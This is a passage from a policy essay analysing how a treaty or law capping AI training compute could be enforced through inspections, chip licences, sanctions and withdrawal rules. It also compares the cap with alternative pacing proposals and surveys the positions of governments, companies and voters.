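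| Syria, chemical | Sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013 | The Security Council ordered disarmament on 27 September 2013 | 37 days |
| Syria, chemical | Attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 | Convention members suspended Syria's vote in April 2021 | Four years |

The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to open any building on demand, inspectors dismantled its secret nuclear weapons programme within a few years. By February 1994 they had removed the last uranium that Iraq could have used in a weapon. These inspections worked, but they depended on a military defeat, which a compute treaty cannot assume.

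North Korea shows that detection can succeed while enforcement fails. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but then collapsed, and North Korea announced its departure again in January 2003. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council that February. The council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until 44 months later, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

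In the first Syrian case, the United States was threatening airstrikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, preferred disarmament. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and by June 2014 had shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. There was no similar bargain after the 2017 attacks. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that November, and the convention's staff had to build a new team, which did not name the Syrian air force as responsible until April 2020.

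In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield defends the IAEA against the charge that it has failed, citing assessments that it has monitored compliance remarkably well. That defence is fair, and North Korea arguably supports it. But a nuclear programme takes years, so governments had time to negotiate after the IAEA raised the alarm, whereas they may have only days to respond to a prohibited training run.

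### Chips, trade and the Security Council

Other states can punish a government by refusing to sell it chips. This is a serious long-term threat to a country that imports all its chips. But an embargo doesn't affect chips the country already has, which may be enough to finish the prohibited training run.

Remote deactivation would work faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or having chips switch themselves off at the cap. If each chip needed a new licence every week and other states stopped issuing them, a violator with 1,000 H100s could perform at most another 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of a run at the MIRI limit. A violator with 10,000 could still finish such a run within the week, so licences for large clusters would have to last about a day. This would also let foreign governments disable hospital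 and bank systems that run on the same chips, and the secure hardware it requires does not yet exist.

Trade sanctions are slower still. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea has kept building weapons under sanctions for two decades. Sanctions can therefore make a state regret keeping an illegal model, but they can hardly stop it from completing one. They also hurt the economies of the states that impose them, which would matter a great deal if the United States or China sanctioned the other.

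The Security Council can order every country, including those outside the treaty, to apply sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, so the United States or China could block action against itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, adds that permanent members can shield their allies too, as Russia did for Syria.

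Under Miotti's proposal, states would report violations to this council and settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No one could therefore rule against a permanent member without its consent. The council in the website draft has no vetoes, so it could find the United States in breach, but it would then have to persuade governments to act on the finding.

Finke assumes that great powers will have no way to switch off each other's chips, and expects reputation to be their main reason to comply. A country that exceeds the limit also risks releasing its rivals from it, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach. This threat is credible because a rival would lose little by carrying it out. But suspending the treaty would also remove the cap, so the threat is useful only before a breach.

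### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the MIRI agreement goes further by allowing a party to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions include cyberattacks on a training project, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

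The legal basis for a military strike is weak. The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, so parties to a compute treaty cannot make a strike lawful by agreeing not to call it aggression, and a country that never joined the treaty has not agreed to any of its terms.

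Scher and colleagues answer that states defend themselves regardless of what treaties allow. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Similar agreements leave the threat of force implicit, but Scher and colleagues think an explicit rule deters violators better and allows limits on the use of force.

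Their examples show that states use force, but not that force protects an inspection regime. After the 1998 bombing, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which for months could not verify what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that had ended years before. Their leaders claimed to have credible evidence, and under Article XII the party that wants to strike judges the evidence for itself.

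The Executive Council's review is a weak safeguard because it starts only after an action has begun, and either of the Council's first two members could veto a ruling against itself. The trigger for action may also be too sensitive. If a university trained a weak model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP without authorisation, the website draft would presume that it was seeking superintelligence, and only the requirement of proportionality would protect it.

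The danger of escalation is greatest between the United States and China, the leading AI powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that both have nuclear weapons, and warns that their leaders could miscalculate in a crisis while handling large amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by two of the people who later drafted the MIRI agreement, questions whether leaders would use sabotage at all. It calls destroying data centres a dramatic escalation and notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

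Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance with or without a treaty. They expect rivals to start with spying and covert interference, then attack openly if those fail. Builders cannot currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

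This argument is persuasive for a huge, visible project, but much less so for 1,000 chips in an ordinary building, which an attacker would first have to find, or for a finished model that its owner has already copied. Covert sabotage also damages trust in a way that sanctions do not. A state whose chips keep failing may blame the monitoring devices that foreign inspectors installed, and remove them.

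A drafter would lose little by leaving Article XII out. Strong states could still threaten force, as they do now, and weaker states would be more willing to sign a treaty that did not purport to authorise attacks on them. If negotiators insist on such a clause, it should at least require advance approval from a majority of the council, not counting the votes of the accused state and the state that wants to act.

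### States that never join, and states that leave

Members can refuse to trade with countries that stay outside the treaty. The website draft would have them presume against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This gave importers a strong reason to join, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. The approach suits chips because few countries make them. It works less well against a country that bought its chips before the treaty existed. The coalition could offer to buy those chips back, or to give the country access to permitted models in return for inspections.

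All the drafts also let a state withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Finke proposes four months' notice, Miotti six, and the MIRI agreement twelve. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not six as Finke states.

Finke wants members to be able to react if an outsider starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members who had to give longer notice of withdrawal might fall behind while they waited. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

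A longer notice period gives the other states more time to negotiate but does not slow the departing state's training once it leaves. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within seven hours of its obligations ending. Scher and colleagues therefore require the departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the notice period, or permanently disable them. They acknowledge finding no real precedent for this. The requirement might work for a small country that imports its chips, but the United States would have to give up hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware, and a government that had decided to race would refuse.

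Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that are put in place before anyone wants to leave the agreement, such as kill switches that each side can use on the other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries. These would be effective, but few governments would accept them at first.

A simpler rule would prevent states from withdrawing to escape an accusation, as North Korea tried to do in 1993: *Notice of withdrawal has no effect while an inspection or a finding of breach remains unresolved. Chips that a Party acquired under this Treaty stay under inspection after it leaves.* The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons similarly keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends.

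### What happens to the model

Stopping a training run doesn't delete the versions of the model already saved, and even a half-trained model may be useful. Sending a 70-billion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than two minutes, so inspectors can never be sure they have deleted every copy.

The drafts differ in how fully they cover the model that a prohibited training run produces. Miotti's ban extends to possession, so anyone who keeps a copy of the model is in breach, and his emergency plans include cutting off public access to a dangerous model. The website draft provides for halting the run but has no rule on deleting or holding the model's parameters.

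A rule that covered only models above the limit would also miss many intercepted runs. In the earlier example, the site has performed about 5.5 × 10^23 operations when inspectors arrive on day 16. The run is illegal because nobody declared it, but the model is still below the cap, and its owner could ask for it back. The following clause would cover it:

1. *This Article applies to any model from a run that was undeclared, unauthorised or above the limit, whether or not the run finished.*
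2. *On an order to stop, the operator shall first disconnect the site from outside networks, then end the run. It shall delete nothing.*
3. *Within 48 hours, the operator shall list every saved version of the model, every copy and everyone who has had access.*
4. *The agency shall keep one encrypted copy as evidence, under keys divided between the agency, the accused Party and a third Party, and oversee the deletion of all others. It shall delete its own copy when the case ends.*
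5. *No one may use, sell or publish the model, develop it further, or train another model on its answers. Keeping an undeclared copy is a continuing breach.*

Safety researchers may want the agency to keep the evidence copy permanently because it would be useful to them. But every government would then know where to steal a forbidden model, and a state might break the cap hoping for access to the copy later. Deleting the copy immediately would destroy the best proof of what the violator built.

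Paragraph 5 is hard to enforce against someone who hides a copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, needs the memory of about 25 H100s, so its owner would have to compress it or run it on a cluster large enough to require registration. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on two H100s. If the parameters are already public, governments can order websites to remove them and prohibit further training, but they should assume that anyone who wants the model has it. The body that reviews the cap would then have to assume that every future violator has access to the model's abilities and whatever others can build from it.

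## Arguments over adopting a cap, and the alternatives

An enforceable cap needs a register of chips, inspectors inside data centres and penalties that someone is willing to impose. Governments should accept these measures only if a cap achieves something lighter rules cannot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers lighter rules. He wants Congress to slow AI development, but the outline he published on 30 November 2026 would do so without limiting compute.

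### The case for a cap

Supporters of a cap mainly want more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things that safe development depends on: progress in making more capable systems safe, the ability to judge how risky a development is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A cap supplies only the third, so it is most useful if the other two are far behind. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that they are far behind. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress.

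How long a cap delays more capable models depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises three- to sixfold a year, new models trained under a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly two and a half to four years to match a model trained with about as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Lowering the limit each year would lengthen the delay.

Someone also has to make good use of the time a cap provides. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of its technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. The company also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Supporters of a long cap care most about progress on alignment, which is much harder to measure.

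A cap's other advantage is that officials can apply it before a dangerous model exists. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to approve.

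Whoever sets a cap has to guess which models are dangerous, and compute is a crude proxy for that. The best argument for a cap is that they make this guess once a year, in public, rather than each time a company has spent a billion dollars on a model and wants to sell it.

### Lost benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers later learned to cure. If Amodei is right about AI's potential, more people will die under a cap that delays such cures.

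A rough calculation shows how much a cap would have to reduce the risk of extinction to justify delaying AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a cap that delays it by one year would lead to 6 million more deaths. With a world population of just over 8 billion, the cap would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone should therefore accept the delay if they put that chance at 1% and think the cap would remove a tenth of it, but not if they think the chance is close to zero.

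KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, since it would hardly forget such a promising technology.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, rejects the kind of estimate this reasoning depends on. Its authors, who have long criticized environmental predictions of catastrophe, distrust precise-looking probabilities of disaster. They expect new risks to resemble old ones and to need less sweeping remedies, though they admit they have no special expertise in AI. Their objection to false precision is fair, but it applies equally to forecasts of how many lives AI will save.

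The loss would also be smaller than calculated if existing models stayed in use, or if medicine mostly needed specialised systems like AlphaFold, which fall well under the limit.

### Violators and countries outside the cap

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog hostile to Amodei, objects that an American law would bind only American companies. It points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November, scores just 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one capability index.

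ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that restricting American companies' compute would shrink their lead over Chinese developers but probably not eliminate it. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They train on American models' answers, adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, and benefit from leaks and theft, so they would gain less from following if American companies slowed down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones.

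These estimates make a short American slowdown look tolerable. They don't show that the United States could hold a strict cap alone for five years, because Chinese developers would keep advancing on their own, though more slowly. A drafter who wants a cap to last several years therefore needs China in the agreement, as Lifland also thinks.

The worry with a treaty is that one member will cheat while the others obey. The cap makes cheating more rewarding because the other members stop advancing. But if existing models stay in use, the violator has to catch up with them before it gains much. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could break a limit of 10^25 FLOP within a month but would still be years away from matching Astra's training compute. A violator that started from a stolen or open model could go much faster, so members would have to protect their existing models as well as watch for new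 ones.

### Power in the hands of the enforcer

The authority that enforces a cap could abuse its power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also fears that the largest companies would write the rules to keep out competitors.

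He was attacking a plan in which officials judge each model separately. A fixed number leaves them less discretion, because a company with political connections gets the same limit as one without. Licences, exemptions and remote control of chips give officials that discretion back. A minister who could switch off any data centre in the country would have alarming power, even if the law mentioned only training runs. Besides allowing courts to review stop orders, the law should therefore separate the people who grant exemptions from those who search for violations.

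Refusing a cap could also concentrate power. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that if AI advances faster than policymakers can respond, they will panic and take blunt measures such as shutting down companies, perhaps moving towards nationalisation. He thinks an orderly slowdown might avoid this. This prediction has little evidence behind it so far, but it is a serious concern for anyone who fears state power over AI.

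### A sudden jump when the limit is lifted

Leicht is more critical of a complete halt, saying that stopping AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position seems like a blunder. Part of the danger is a sudden jump in capability, because companies can keep buying chips to serve users during a cap, and researchers can keep improving algorithms. If the limit rose from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP overnight, a company with a million H100s could train a model at the new limit within 29 days. That model would use a hundred times the compute of any that the old cap had allowed, and nobody would have studied models of the sizes in between.

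Lifland's forecasts lend this some support. His group's model predicts that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Even so, the company would recover nearly all the lost time, because its other research advances while the run is delayed. No government has ever lifted a compute cap, so there is no direct evidence of what happens after a long one ends.

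The obvious remedy is to raise the limit in stages, which can work only while the treaty or statute stays in force. With increases of at most threefold a year, it would take five steps to get from 10^25 to 10^27, and researchers could study each generation before the next. If the treaty collapsed or a new Congress repealed the statute, every company could start its largest run the same week. A limit on chip production would still help then, because companies would have fewer chips to train on, but it would also leave fewer for serving users. The objection is strongest against a cap with a fixed expiry date and no limit on hardware.

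### Amodei's outline

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

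A treaty that bound China and that inspectors could verify would answer the first reason, and the second depends on how large the risk is. The third matters most. The blogger thezvi finds no explanation, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, of why Amodei believes it or how he would notice that he was wrong. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country. None of the three reasons is an argument against a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would let companies keep training models as large as today's.

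Amodei proposes five rules for the companies with the most advanced models:

- They would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
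- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- An agency would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He prefers the last rule to a compute cap. Its advantage is that it does not restrict large but harmless models. But Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds, and officials may learn that a model has crossed one only after the company has trained it.

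The waiting period is more original. If a company finished a model on 1 March and had to wait 90 days, it could not use the model to develop the next one until 30 May, though there would probably be exceptions for safety work. Staff would have time to study the model before it influenced its successor. But they could keep using the previous model for development in the meantime, and a company might avoid the wait by releasing a large improvement as ten small ones, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

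Compute would still help determine which developers the rules cover. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Hot Air reports the complaint that this is only 1% of the compute the leading models now use, so a law with that threshold would also cover much smaller companies. The June framework largely avoids this problem because it covers only developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

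### Limits on research, and a conditional treaty

Another proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have companies disclose how they use their chips and then limit the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses the freed chips to serve customers and do safety research.

A training cap restricts the largest run but allows any number of small experiments. A limit on shares does roughly the opposite. Under a 15% limit, a company with a million H100s could still put 150,000 of them into a run of 10^27 FLOP and finish in a little over six months. The limit also allows more compute as companies buy chips. If a company doubled its stock every year, 15% of its chips would equal 64% of its original stock after about two years. A government serious about slowing AI would have reason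 to use both rules.

Leicht warns that companies could easily game such limits. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen accept that basic disclosures are too weak to verify a slowdown. But they argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%, even against companies trying hard to cheat.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several of these measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
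|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| A 15% limit on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

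The group favours limits on research compute, and its estimates come from its own model with wide uncertainty, but they are still useful for comparing the measures. Even the strongest measure gains only a year, which Larsen and Dean call most likely insufficient. They would use that year to put a more durable regime in place, such as the MIRI agreement.

A treaty could also make a halt depend on what auditors find. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a "conditional" treaty under which developers that cross a compute threshold come under strict oversight rather than having to stop. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

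Governments might sign this more readily than a cap, because it forbids nothing in advance. It would need many of the same counting rules and chip registers, so it could also make a cap easier to introduce later. Its weakness, as Westover describes, is that the institutes would have to judge whether models are safe, which nobody knows how to do. They would also have to halt a powerful member's most valuable project on contested evidence. A useful compromise, close to a cap with exemptions, would be to reverse the default: *Training above the threshold may not begin until the institutes have approved it.*

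### Where governments, companies and the public stand

President Trump has argued that rules should be milder because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His administration has also opposed international control of AI in general, which would include a compute treaty with an inspecting agency. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

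**The United States and China.** Trump is more willing to deal with China directly. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both measures let the two governments warn and consult each other, but neither measure restricts AI training. The presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen has not led either country to adopt a compute limit.

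China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Hot Air. The same post also notes that China's own AI safety framework warns of AI that increasingly speeds up its own improvement, so the two governments at least share a concern. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures, which any later cap would need.

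Hours after Amodei's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Diario TI reports that their plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. But IFP says that over 1,300 people at the leading companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

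Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for in his essays. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the company's October draft bill, which would let the government block a model's release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in a post that Common Dreams reprinted that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay.

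Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and The Business Times reports that their victories have made safety legislation more likely. That does not mean a cap is likely. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Amodei opposes overriding state laws broadly. He has endorsed three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act, and negotiators are trying to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

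Only one of the current American proposals would put a number on training compute:

| Proposal or agreement | What it would restrict | Limit on training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Large training runs for now, superintelligence permanently | Yes, until the pause ends |
| Amodei's outline | Models that fail tests or pass capability thresholds | No |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | How capable AI becomes | None reported |
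| September Senate draft | Unsafe models | None reported |
| The three chip bills | Exports of chips and equipment | No |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Nothing | No |

Voters seem to favour caution on AI, but pollsters have mostly asked about safety in general. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Business Times reports growing concern since then about AI's security risks and economic effects. A politician can reasonably cite this evidence as support for regulation, but it doesn't show whether voters would accept a limit of 10^25 FLOP, foreign inspectors in American data centres, or a slower arrival of new medicines.
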